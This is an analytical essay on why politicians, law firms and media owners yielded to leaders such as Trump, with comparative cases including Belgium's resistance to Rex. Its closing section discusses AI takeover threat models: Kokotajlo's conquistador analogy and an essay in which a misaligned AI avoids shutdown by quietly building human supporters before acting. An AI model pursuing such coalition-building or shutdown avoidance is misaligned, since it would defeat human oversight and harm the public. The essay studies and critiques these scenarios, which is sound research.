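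Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey all won early rulings that blocked the president's orders against them, then won final judgments between 2 May and 27 June 2025. The first judgment was in the Perkins Coie case. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Howell (2025) wrote that no president had ever issued such an order against a law firm, and found that the order was unlawful retaliation.

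The nine firms that settled are hard to compare with the four that sued because the two groups mostly faced different kinds of pressure. Hampson and Maizel (2025), in *Ethics & Independence in Trump's War on Big Law*, point out that only six firms faced an order or a presidential memorandum. Four of them sued, one settled, and Covington did neither but later signed briefs supporting the four. Most of the other eight settling firms were trying to end EEOC inquiries, and Willkie Farr and Cadwalader began negotiating before receiving either an order or an EEOC letter. These eight firms had no order to challenge in court, but they also gave in to much weaker pressure than the four had resisted.

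The fairest comparison is therefore between Paul Weiss and the four firms that sued. Paul Weiss earns more of its income from corporate deals, which often need government approval, while the others rely more on litigation. A firm that clients hire to fight in court may even benefit from being seen to fight. Because only one firm in this comparison settled, the effect of its business can't be separated from that of its leaders' character.

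### Why the firms did not act together

A judge had blocked a nearly identical order eight days before Paul Weiss made its deal, so the firm can't have settled simply because it expected to lose in court. Karp wrote in an email to his colleagues that the order could easily have destroyed the firm, because clients might leave even if it won. He had hoped other firms would support it, but some were approaching its clients and recruiting its lawyers.

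Under American professional rules, law firms cannot stop departing lawyers from competing with them, so a partner can leave and take clients along. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has ten partners who each bring in 10 a year, and that rent and salaries cost 40. The partners split the remaining 60, so each gets 6. A rival offers each partner 4.5 to move. If two leave, the other eight get 5 each and stay. If three leave, the other seven would get only about 4.3 each, so they leave too and the firm collapses. All ten would prefer that the firm survive, but a partner who expects three colleagues to leave will earn more by leaving too.

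This resembles a bank run. An unlawful order can start one, and a court victory may come too late to stop it. The partners most able to leave are also those whose departure would hurt the firm most. Peter Zeughauser, a consultant to law firms, told the legal writer David Lat that the firms that made deals had yielded to their highest-earning partners and to large clients who supported Trump, as well as to the government (Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up to Trump* (2025)).

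Firms therefore had a coordination problem among their own partners as well as with one another. A promise by the largest firms not to recruit from a targeted rival would have helped with both, but each firm stood to gain by breaking it. Firms also had little reason to fight the orders when others might win for them. The rulings for the four firms made it riskier for Trump to issue new orders against anyone, including firms that had said nothing.

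More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, but few of the largest did. Hampson and Maizel found that 81 of the hundred highest-earning firms had taken no public position. Measured by revenue, 18.5% had settled, 7.5% had resisted and 74% had stayed silent.

The civil rights lawyer John Relman tried to rally firms and partners he had known for decades, but met with "surprising equivocation". In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), he argues that the firms could have stopped Trump if they had stuck together, and that their failure to do so encouraged Trump to put the same pressure on universities. Columbia, Brown and others made separate deals, while Harvard went to court.

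The four firms that sued won without the others' help, though nobody can test what a united profession would have achieved. Their victories may also have stopped the run of settlements. All nine deals came between 20 March and 11 April, before any of the final rulings, and there were still only nine in November 2026. Trump also issued no more such orders after the one against Susman Godfrey on 9 April, so the courts may have discouraged him, the firms or both.

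The deals also helped the firms that sued, because Howell cited Paul Weiss's quick settlement as evidence of how coercive the orders were. If Trump ever tried to enforce the deals, the settling firms could use the rulings to argue that they had agreed under unlawful threats.

### Who brings cases against the government

According to a Washington Post count that Lat cites, large firms represented the challengers in 15% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September 2025, down from roughly 75% in the comparable period of 2017. Almost 90% of the firms suing the administration in 2025 had fewer than 500 lawyers.

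Evidence beyond their smaller share of cases suggests that large firms withdrew. Hampson and Maizel report that even firms without deals were turning down pro bono cases because they feared retribution. Lat found that advocacy groups were turning cases away for lack of staff, which is when they would normally ask a large firm for help. The smaller share alone doesn't show that large firms took fewer cases, because Trump issued far more orders in 2025 than in 2017. If large firms had taken 30 of 40 cases in the first period and 45 of 300 in the second (invented figures), their share would have fallen from 75% to 15% even though they took more cases.

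Lat suspects the reason was fear. But some firms may have been following their clients, who were friendlier to Trump in 2025 than in 2017. The count also begins in January, before Trump had targeted any firm. Still, leaders of large firms had an obvious reason to be afraid, and Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes the small firms that replaced the large ones as less fearful of retribution.

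Paul Clement, who left Kirkland and now runs a small firm, told Lat that small firms are good at appeals but find it harder to run long trials that need a lot of money and people. A government can therefore weaken the courts as a check by making some cases too expensive to bring, even if it takes no action against judges.

### The government's reasons and the appeal

In a brief of 6 March 2026, the Justice Department lawyer Abhishek Kambli defended the orders by saying that the firms posed risks to national security and discriminated by race in hiring. He argued that judges cannot tell the president what to say, how to handle security clearances, or whether to have agencies investigate discrimination (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* (2026)).

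His argument about clearances is the strongest, because courts usually let the president decide who can see secrets. But the president normally makes those decisions person by person. Molly Gaston, a former Justice Department official, pointed out that Trump had not reviewed whether individual lawyers could be trusted, and that the orders openly attacked the firms for their lawyers and cases (Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* (2026)). The Paul Weiss deal also makes the security argument hard to believe. Trump lifted the order against that firm within days in return for free legal work and changes to hiring, neither of which affects whether a lawyer can be trusted with classified documents. The concern about discrimination fits the deals better, since all nine firms made promises about hiring, but it does not explain why the firms' clients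 should lose government contracts.

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court in Washington that it would drop its appeals, which would have left the four firms' victories in place. Within 24 hours it changed its mind, and the court let it continue. Relman suspects that the White House wanted to keep its hold over the nine settling firms, whose promises would be harder to enforce once the orders were permanently struck down. The White House may also just have wanted to avoid looking weak. The department gave no public explanation that would confirm either motive.

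Three judges, two appointed by Barack Obama and one by Trump, heard the case on 14 May. Kambli asked them to judge each part of the orders separately, so that the clearance suspensions might survive even if the rest did not. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports his position that no court could review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

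### What settling cost

Lat, who criticised the firms' retreat from the courts, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that things had not turned out so badly for those that settled. That November, Kirkland & Ellis gave three Democratic lawmakers figures that support his view.

Kirkland had promised $125 million. By its own account, it had done 6,491 hours of free work for federal agencies and an investment vehicle linked to a trade deal with Japan. It valued this work at $11.8 million, or about $1,800 an hour. About $4 million of this was for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Defense Department (ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026)). The $11.8 million was about 0.13% of the firm's 2024 revenue of nearly $9 billion.

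Kirkland also estimated that it had done $18.7 million of free work for outside clients in causes on Trump's list. *Big Law sold out to save itself*, by the Democratic lawyer Elias, cites MS NOW for this figure. The two sums together make up about a quarter of what Kirkland promised, although about two-fifths of the time between the deal and the end of Trump's term had passed. Kirkland might have done some of the outside work without the deal.

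The firm also refused some requests. It turned down work on the census, on renaming the Kennedy Center (a performing arts centre in Washington) and on a plan for mail ballots, and it rejected a veterans' group's request connected with a triumphal arch that Trump wants to build. According to Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, Kirkland told Congress that the only written statement of the deal's terms was Trump's post announcing it. Because the terms were vague, Trump could ask for more and the firm could refuse.

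Settling was also arguably the responsible choice. A law firm's leaders have obligations to the thousands of people who work there and to clients in the middle of a case. If they sincerely believed the firm might collapse before a court could save it, $40 million of free work over four years was a small concession.

Critics reply that the danger was smaller than it seemed and that the deals did not protect the firms that made them. Relman notes that all four firms that sued reported higher profits per partner in 2025 than in 2024. This is good evidence that suing was not ruinous. To show that it was more profitable than settling, he would also need to compare profits at the nine firms that settled. He says those nine have lost partners and clients and damaged their reputations, but he gives no figures.

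The better evidence that settling backfired comes from July 2026. The American Bar Association had sued the government over its treatment of law firms and wanted the messages of Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals although he held no government post. The Justice Department responded by demanding the same messages from the firms. As Masnick (2026) describes in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, the four firms that had sued also received subpoenas, but the nine that had settled were in a more awkward position because some feared that Trump would issue an executive order against them after all if they resisted.

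A firm that still fears an order sixteen months after making a deal to avoid one did not get a credible commitment from Trump. He gave up nothing by making the deal, and no court was likely to hold him to it. He could not easily enforce the firms' promises either, which is probably why Kirkland could give so little.

The firms that settled also face pressure from Democrats. The three lawmakers call Kirkland's deal coerced and corrupt, while the firm denies any quid pro quo (The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026)). Skadden answered their questions with a three-sentence letter (Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and can then compel fuller answers.

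Settling has embarrassed the firms but has so far cost them fairly little money. The greater harm falls on people who cannot find a lawyer to challenge the government. Because the firms do not suffer that harm, a firm leader who considers only the firm's finances will tend to settle too easily.

### ABC and Paramount

Media owners faced a similar choice when Trump sued them in his personal capacity. In March 2024 the ABC presenter George Stephanopoulos said on air that a jury had found Trump liable for rape, when it had found him liable for sexual abuse. Trump sued for defamation. In December 2024, a month before he returned to office, ABC agreed to pay $15 million towards his presidential library and $1 million towards his legal fees, and published a note of regret.

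ABC had ordinary legal reasons to settle. Its presenter, Stephanopoulos, had made a mistake and was about to testify under oath, and a judge had refused to dismiss the case. ABC's owner, Disney, had no single large government decision pending, but ABC's local stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, and Trump had said during the campaign that ABC should lose its licence.

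Paramount, which owned CBS, had a much stronger legal defence and far more reason to want the government's goodwill. Trump sued over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. *60 Minutes* had broadcast one part of her answer to a question, and another CBS programme had broadcast a different part. He used a Texas law meant to protect consumers from deceptive business practices, and eventually demanded $20 billion. Editing an interview is normal journalism, and many media lawyers thought his case was very weak.

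At the time, Paramount was trying to complete an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance, which needed the FCC's approval because CBS's station licences would change hands. On 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to settle for $16 million, most of it for Trump's presidential library, and did not apologise. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two to one. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

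Paramount said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the merger. The sequence of events does not disprove this, since companies often settle weak cases to be rid of them. But $16 million is a large settlement for a claim that would probably have failed, and it was only 0.2% of the merger's value.

### Threats, rewards or both

Paramount seems to have paid to avoid a punishment rather than to gain a favour, because a neutral FCC would probably have approved the merger. The merger raised few obvious competition problems, and the political argument was mostly about CBS's news coverage. The distinction made little difference to Paramount's controlling shareholder, Shari Redstone, since her family was about to receive a large payment for its stake and a delay might have made the sale fall through.

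The law firms mostly faced threats. In return for settling, they avoided an order or an investigation that they should not have faced anyway. Threats also cost Trump far less than bribes had cost Montesinos, who paid Peru's largest television channel $1.5 million a month. Trump collected $16 million from each of two American networks. The comparison exaggerates Trump's power, because Montesinos's bribes bought control over each day's news, which Trump did not get.

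Newspapers were more willing to fight. Trump sued The Wall Street Journal in July 2025 for at least $10 billion over an article about a birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein, and The New York Times in September for $15 billion over its reporting on Trump. Both chose to defend themselves in court. Newspapers don't need a licence to publish, and neither company was waiting for a government decision as important to it as approval of the Skydance merger was to Paramount. Licences don't fully explain the difference, though, because the Murdoch family, which controls the Journal, also controls Fox, whose many television stations need them.

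Suing did not always work. In February 2025 the White House excluded the Associated Press from small presidential events because the news agency would not call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The agency sued and won in April, but in June an appeals court suspended most of the ruling, so the White House could keep the agency out of the Oval Office while the case went on.

ABC's experience in September 2025 suggests that viewers can change how a media owner responds to government pressure. After the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said broadcasters could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Two large owners of local stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, dropped Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar was seeking FCC approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion.

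Hundreds of actors and writers signed a public letter defending Kimmel, many viewers cancelled their Disney subscriptions, and some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, criticised Carr. Disney still needed its licences, but giving in was now losing it subscribers. It put Kimmel back on the air within a week, and Nexstar and Sinclair resumed broadcasting his show a few days later.

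## What the cases share, and a contrasting case from Belgium

In each of the six cases, people who could have obstructed a leader let him proceed or helped him. Their rewards ranged from nothing to $1.5 million a month. The table compares the terms of each arrangement. The column on beliefs is the least certain, because most gatekeepers explained themselves only afterwards, when they had reputations to protect.

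| Case | Gatekeepers | Offered | Threatened | What they believed | Did the leader deliver? | How it ended or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Conservative politicians, Centre Party | Ministries; guarantees for parliament and the Church | Nazi violence | Conservatives thought they could control Hitler; Centre deputies did not want to vote alone | Ministries yes, guarantees no | One-party rule by July 1933 |
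| Peru, 1998–2000 | Judges, legislators, television owners | Cash, jobs, favours in court | Exposure, loss of a channel | Everyone involved would keep quiet | Yes, month by month | Collapsed after a leaked tape |
| Venezuela, 1999–2007 | Supreme Court, Venevisión | Survival, never in writing | Abolition of the court, loss of a licence | Giving way would save the institution | Court replaced within months; Venevisión's licence renewed | Chávez stayed in power with a loyal court and softer news |
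| Hungary, 2010–2026 | Media owners, businessmen | State advertising, public contracts | Loss of both | Fidesz would stay in power, and many agreed with it | Yes, to owners who stayed loyal | Fell apart after the 2026 election |
| United States, 2015–2026 | Republican leaders | Judges, tax cuts, endorsements | Primary challengers | Democrats would be worse, and the courts would hold | Mostly on policy, not always on endorsements | Weaker since the defeat of November 2026 |
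| United States, 2025–2026 | Law firms, media owners | An end to orders, inquiries and lawsuits | Loss of clients or of official approval | A court victory might come too late | So far, but some firms still fear new orders | No new law-firm deals since April 2025 |

The leaders mostly kept their word to people they would need again. Montesinos wanted friendly news every evening and Orbán wanted it at every election, so both kept paying for it. Hitler needed the Centre Party's votes only once, and Chávez needed the old Supreme Court only until he could replace it. A gatekeeper who permanently gives up a power has nothing left to trade. A leader's future needs are therefore a better guide to whether he will keep a promise than his apparent sincerity.

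Gatekeepers who let a leader into office tended to misjudge him. Papen and Caldera were dealing with men who had never governed, so they had no record in office to judge them by. An outsider at that stage also has no state money or police, so he can offer little except a share in a future government. Most gatekeepers who faced a leader later knew whom they were dealing with. Kaas had described the Nazi danger in public, and the senators of 2021 had been in the Capitol when the mob broke in, so more information about the leader would probably not have changed their votes.

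Montesinos hid his bribes because judges and news programmes are useful to a government only while the public thinks they are independent. But because the bribes were secret, one leaked tape could bring down his whole network. Anyone could count Orbán's advertising in the newspapers, and Trump announced the law firms' deals himself. Open deals can't be exposed by a leak and show other gatekeepers that people like them are giving in, but can't easily survive a change of government.

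Threats carry little risk for a leader when everybody yields, but carrying them out provoked protests in Lima, lost Chávez votes and led to four court defeats for Trump. Rewards take more resources from the start, though they give people a stake in keeping the leader in power. In Hungary that stake proved weak, and Orbán's media empire broke up almost as quickly as Republican senators grew bolder after their party's defeat. Most of these people, whether bought or frightened, were loyal only while they expected the leader to stay in power, and Hitler removed that weakness by abolishing free elections.

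### The trouble with studying only failures

These patterns come from cases in which gatekeepers failed, so we can't tell from them what refusal would have achieved. Suppose party leaders in 30 democracies ally with a dangerous outsider, and six of those democracies collapse. Party leaders in ten other democracies refuse, and two of those democracies collapse. The risk of collapse is 20% in both groups. But someone who studied only the eight collapses would find an alliance in six of them and conclude that alliances destroy democracies.

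In *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, Van Lit (2026) criticizes much of the research on democratic decline for this. He adds that some democracies look resilient only because nothing has tested them, like a driver who never wears a seatbelt and has never crashed. The useful comparison is with a democracy that survived a serious threat.

Capoccia, in *Defence of democracy against the extreme right in inter-war Europe*, sorts 22 countries that were more or less democratic around 1920 by whether their democracy survived. Twelve lost it. Only two of these, Italy and Germany, were taken over by an extremist party that formally respected the constitution. In the other ten, a coup or the government itself ended democratic rule. Of the ten democracies that survived, Capoccia singles out the three where extremists had been strongest: Czechoslovakia, Finland and Belgium.

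### Belgium, 1936–37

Belgium's challenger was Rex, an authoritarian Catholic movement led by Léon Degrelle, the young director of a Catholic publishing house. It became a party in February 1936 and campaigned mainly against corruption in the traditional parties, above all the Catholic Party. In the election of 24 May it won 11.5% of the vote and 21 of the 202 seats in the lower chamber. The Flemish National League (VNV), also authoritarian, won 16 seats, and the Communists won nine. The Catholic Party fell from 79 seats to 61.

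Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* uses the term "border party" for a moderate party that sits next to the extremists on the political spectrum. Because it is the party losing voters to them, it has the strongest reason to move towards them or make a deal. In Germany, Hugenberg's party did both. In Belgium, almost all of Rex's voters came from the Catholic Party, which had cut all ties with Rex before the election. Afterwards, one wing of the party wanted an alliance with Degrelle in a "bloc d'ordre", a coalition for law and order, but the party's leader, Hubert Pierlot, kept it in a coalition with the Liberals and Socialists.

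The refusal was not complete, because in December 1936 the party's Flemish wing reached an agreement in principle with the VNV, which had made its own pact with Degrelle two months earlier. The Christian trade unions and the bishops objected, and the agreement was never carried out. Capoccia thinks the agreement may even have helped, by reducing the appeal of one large right-wing front that would have included Rex.

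King Leopold III also backed the centre. After the election Belgium went a month without a government, while strikes shut down several industrial sites and Rex gained from the confusion. The king summoned the leaders of the three parties' quarrelling factions and asked them to accept a joint cabinet. Two days later they had one, under Paul van Zeeland, a technocrat close to the Catholics who did not sit in parliament. His government banned a mass Rexist demonstration in Brussels, kept Degrelle off state radio, arrested some Rexist journalists and activists, and sped up trials already under way.

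In March 1937 Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels by having one of his deputies resign, along with every substitute who could have taken the seat. He then ran for it himself. The three governing parties asked van Zeeland to run against him, and the Communists put up no candidate. According to *Degrelle lijdt nederlaag*, a Dutch-language account, only the VNV supported Degrelle, while the right-wing Catholic daily *De Standaard* told its readers to abstain. Two days before the vote, the bishops urged Catholics not to vote for Degrelle. Time's *Belgium* reported that Cardinal Van Roey, who headed the Belgian Church, called Rexism "a danger to the country and the Church" and rebuked in advance anyone who cast a blank ballot.

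On 11 April van Zeeland won 275,840 votes and Degrelle 69,242, with 18,368 blank or invalid ballots (United Press Association's *Heavy Defeat*). That comes to about 76%, 19% and 5% of the ballots. Time gave the blank share as 18%, probably by misreading the number of ballots. Degrelle blamed the cardinal for his defeat, which let him avoid admitting that most Brussels voters had rejected him.

Degrelle had not lost many supporters. The Spectator (1937) pointed out that Rex and the Flemish nationalists together had won 73,721 votes there in May 1936, so their combined vote fell by only about 6%. But the other parties stopped him from gaining votes in a contest he had chosen in order to show that his support was growing. Capoccia dates Rex's decline from this defeat. In the April 1939 election, Rex kept only four of its 21 seats. The VNV, with which the Flemish Catholics had been willing to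 deal, went from 16 seats to 17.

### Whether Belgium was simply easier

In some ways it was. Capoccia measures the strength of a challenge by the share of seats that all extremist parties held at their peak. That share was a little under a quarter in Belgium, whereas the Nazis and Communists together held just over half the seats in the German parliament elected in November 1932. Belgium's three traditional parties held 154 of the 202 seats, so they could refuse Rex and still govern. German conservatives who refused Hitler would have been left with a chancellor ruling by decree, as they had been since 1930.

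The Catholic leaders also gave up less than it might seem, because an alliance with Rex and the VNV would have had 98 seats, four short of a majority. They had help, too, from a Church that most of the voters in question respected, while Republican leaders in 2016 had no such ally.

Finland and Czechoslovakia faced harder tests, since extremists there held about a third of the seats. In Finland the danger came from the Lapua Movement, which used violence against Communists and at first had the support of much of the conservative establishment. Under its pressure, parliament passed harsh laws that drove the Communists out of public life. The moderate parties then had less reason to tolerate Lapua's violence, and most of them distanced themselves from the movement. When it attempted an armed uprising in early 1932, President Svinhufvud used the emergency powers in those laws to defeat and ban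 it. Many Finnish conservatives had been semi-loyal for about two years, but they changed course early enough for democracy to survive.

In Czechoslovakia, the right wing of the Agrarian Party planned a governing alliance with the Sudeten German Home Front, a new German nationalist party. They expected it to win fifteen or twenty seats and follow their lead. In the 1935 election it took about two-thirds of the German vote and came within one seat of being the largest party in parliament. The Agrarians thus learned before forming an alliance that they had misjudged their partner, which Papen learned about Hitler only afterwards. Another Agrarian leader, Milan Hodža, sided with President Masaryk and his successor, Edvard Beneš, and the democratic coalition held until Germany dismembered the country.

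So a weak opponent clearly helps, but it isn't the whole explanation. The three democracies that survived suggest that refusing an alliance can work when the moderate parties still have a majority between them, though they don't prove that an alliance would have ended democracy. Capoccia finds it plausible that different choices would have brought these democracies much closer to breakdown. But Rex, with 21 seats, would have been a junior partner in any Belgian coalition, and Degrelle might have failed where Hitler succeeded.

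Capoccia also acknowledges that governments restrict political rights when they ban rallies and keep opponents off the radio, and that they can become authoritarian themselves if they go too far. Van Zeeland used these powers against a party that opposed democracy. An elected aggrandizer who inherited them would claim that his own opponents opposed democracy too.

### Parties built around one leader

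Capoccia's argument rests on five countries whose outcomes he knew when he chose them. Larger data sets allow a broader test. If party leaders can restrain an elected leader, democracy should decline more often under leaders whose parties are too weak to restrain them.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, scored the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on how far each dominated his or her party. Eight of their ten indicators cover the leader's life before taking office, such as whether the leader founded the party, how long he or she had been a member, and earlier posts held for the party. This avoids a circular argument, because experts are more likely to call a leader a populist after an attack on the courts, and the label then can't be used to explain the attack.

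The simplest indicator is whether the leader founded the party. Among founders, 8.9% presided over a steep decline in democracy, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its level when they took over, compared with 2.9% of other leaders. Another 2 figures cover complete collapse, sometimes through a military coup, which 12.5% of founders and 3.9% of the others presided over. Founders tend to win in younger and weaker democracies, which accounts for some of the gap, so Frantz and colleagues also compared leaders of the same country, allowing for worldwide trends and for how democratic the country already was. The yearly risk of a steep decline was still about 2.2% under leaders who dominated their parties, compared with just over 1% under those who did not.

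They give three reasons. Politicians in a new party have no history of working together, so they find it harder to organise against the leader. Many owe their posts to him and could not win without him. And a leader who has risen through an established party has usually spent years bargaining and compromising, which may make him less inclined to grab power.

The first two reasons change how the gatekeepers' failure should be understood. Many of these politicians had little independence to give up under pressure, because the leader had picked people who lacked it. Refusal would have had to come earlier, from the old parties or from voters. Leaders can also take away the independence of a party that once had it. Orbán helped found Fidesz, and between 2002 and 2010 he gained control over the choice of its local leaders and all its parliamentary candidates, according to CNAS's *Democracy under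 Threat* (2023), a Washington think tank's summary of this research.

The founder test does not flag Trump, who took over one of the oldest parties in the world. It does flag Rafael Caldera, who created a party for his 1993 campaign. He scored well above his predecessors on the index, though below Chávez, and he left office when his term ended. Most founders do not destroy democracy, so founding a party is only a warning sign. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because only 27 leaders in the data presided over a steep decline, and a crisis that discredits the old parties, as in Venezuela, may both bring a founder to power and leave democracy fragile.

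### Leaders or voters

Researchers disagree about how much voters are to blame. The political scientist Larry Bartels defended them in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), a study of Europe. In his account, Hungarians in 2010 and Poles in 2015 voted for a change of government and learned only afterwards that the winners meant to remake the political system. In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, Carothers and Hartnett (2024) reached a similar conclusion about twelve countries, including Hungary, India, Turkey and the United States.

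Carothers and Hartnett were testing the popular idea that voters turn against democracy when it fails to make their lives better. In the five years before the decisive election, inequality fell in eight of the twelve countries and poverty in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had a major economic downturn. Only three of the winners, Trump, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, had specifically campaigned on undemocratic actions. They conclude that the main failure was that courts, parliaments and other institutions did not stop predatory leaders.

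Carothers and Hartnett's evidence on campaigns is strong. Their evidence on the economy is weaker, because all twelve countries they studied backslid. It shows that democracy can decline without rising inequality, but not whether inequality makes decline more likely. Stokes (2026), in *Why Elected Leaders Subvert Democracy*, argues that it does, because high inequality feeds grievance and distrust that such leaders exploit. Carothers and Hartnett found that most of the twelve countries were no more unequal than their neighbours, but in a region like Latin America the neighbours are very unequal too. "Failure to constrain" is also true almost by definition wherever a leader has dismantled the checks on his power, so it leaves open whether the gatekeepers could have stopped him.

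The best-known evidence that voters fail to punish undemocratic candidates comes from an experiment by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, published in 2020 as *Democracy in America?* They asked Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. In the contests most like real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and held their parties' usual views, an undemocratic candidate lost only about 3.5 percentage points, according to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025). To punish such a candidate, voters had to choose an opponent whose policies they disliked, and few were willing to do so.

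A penalty of that size changes the result only in close races. A candidate who would have won 52% drops to 48.5% and loses, while one who would have won 60% still wins comfortably. American voters can therefore punish undemocratic conduct in a close national election, but hardly at all in the safe seats that most members of Congress hold, where primary voters effectively choose the winner.

Voters do penalise several kinds of democratic violation whichever party commits them. But *How Withheld Punishment* describes another experiment in which people were more willing to support policies that weaken democratic norms when their own party held power. The gap more than doubled when the researchers first asked participants to list ways the other party threatened them.

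Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are describing different moments. Carothers and Hartnett mostly explain how a leader first wins, whereas Graham and Svolik measured how much undemocratic conduct voters will overlook once they know about it. People can elect someone without wanting an attack on the courts and then forgive it when it comes. Carothers and Hartnett accept this, and cite Graham and Svolik's finding to explain why several of these leaders stayed popular. They found that in Brazil, Poland and the United States, undemocratic conduct reduced leaders' support at the edges of their coalitions but barely affected it among core supporters.

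The cases also give reason not to treat a leader's popularity as free consent. Before Turkey's 2023 election, the state television channel gave President Erdoğan's campaign 32 hours of coverage and his main challenger 32 minutes.

Party leaders also affect what voters forgive. In *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026), a Democracy Paradox interview, Frantz argued that most people have no time to study whether a change to the courts is dangerous, so they watch how politicians they trust react. After January 2021, she said, Republican voters saw their leaders fall into line and concluded that nothing was badly wrong. She contrasted this with Britain, where Conservatives turned on Boris Johnson over parties held during the Covid lockdowns. The comparison is loose, because Johnson had not attacked an election and his party could remove him by itself. But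 her general point is plausible, so the voters in Graham and Svolik's study may be forgiving partly because nobody on their own side has told them not to be.

*The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (Frantz and colleagues, 2023) goes further, treating public support for illiberal leaders as largely a product of backsliding. This is probably an overstatement, because voters also influence politicians. In the model by Hollyer and colleagues, for example, a party tolerates a leader because he wins votes it could not win without him. The Republicans who voted to impeach or convict Trump showed their voters very clearly that they opposed him, but many of those voters followed Trump instead.

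Van Lit's results give some support to each side. He compared 50 episodes in which an elected leader weakened democracy with countries where democracy did not decline. He did this for 21 factors, each time matching countries that were alike in every institutional respect except the factor being tested. Lower ideological polarization consistently made decline less likely, and no single formal institution had a comparable effect. This fits Graham and Svolik's argument, since voters give up less by deserting their party when the other side's policies are closer to their own. It also counts against relying on stronger courts or parliaments alone, though several institutions together might still make a difference. Van Lit did not test the effect of what party leaders decided at the critical moment.

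Whether voters would follow party leaders who refused is still disputed, and may depend on how early the leaders refuse. Belgium's Catholic leaders broke with Degrelle three months before his party first stood for parliament, when few people had yet voted for him. By Trump's second impeachment trial, Republican voters had supported him in two presidential elections, and most of their party's leaders had urged them to.

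## Scenarios and evidence of AI systems winning human helpers

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Unlike Hitler or Chávez, such a system would start with no party, no voters and no legal claim to office, and its developers could switch it off. Several writers have argued that it could make up for this by winning human allies, as elected leaders do when they dismantle democratic checks. These scenarios are about the future, and the evidence so far is more modest. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email and payment cards, have hired workers and contacted strangers for help, and chatbots have changed the minds of members of the public.

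### Conquerors with local allies

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that an AI could take over even if it began in a single laboratory with few resources of its own. He cites three soldiers of the early sixteenth century as precedents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many came from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and he offered them the chance to end it. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage, allied with some of the Inca generals and then ruled through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and exploited local conflicts to gain allies as he captured ports around the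 Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force with modestly better technology and strategy can conquer a much larger society if it can turn part of that society against the rest. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. He is describing a coordination problem, because people obey the claimant they expect others to obey.

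In Kokotajlo's AI version, a group of people with AI advisers defeats a rival group without them. That victory is what the AI's helpers gain. He assumes that the AI's advantage in cunning would be about as large as the conquistadors' was. He also doesn't explain the most important step, how the advisers take power, and writes only that they have "somehow" become the real rulers by the end.

The main objection is that the conquistadors succeeded because the societies they attacked were already in disarray. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After readers argued that disease was important, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew that limit, saying he had read three long histories and that his original claim was correct.

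His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold strategic ports, so his success is weaker evidence about taking over a whole society. The Maya, who had no single ruler for the Spanish to capture, held out much longer than the Aztecs. The conquests of Mexico and Peru may therefore have depended less on chaos than on a central government to seize and many people who disliked their rulers more than they feared the newcomers. Hollyer and colleagues' model of parties and charismatic leaders suggests that polarized democracies come close to meeting the second condition.

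Kokotajlo chose only successful conquerors as his examples. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he mentioned several expeditions that had probably starved in the Americas and said there had likely been failed attempts to conquer India, but he had no count. His selection has the same problem as a study of only the democracies that collapsed. He acknowledges that the cases prove nothing about AI.

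Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties and dominated the peoples who had helped them. But a reader in the published discussion of the talk pointed out that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, kept a favoured status after the conquest.

### Building a movement first

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, describes an AI that can influence what many people believe but would risk being shut down if it openly tried to seize power. The AI's safest plan would be to build a large movement of human supporters before acting against human interests.

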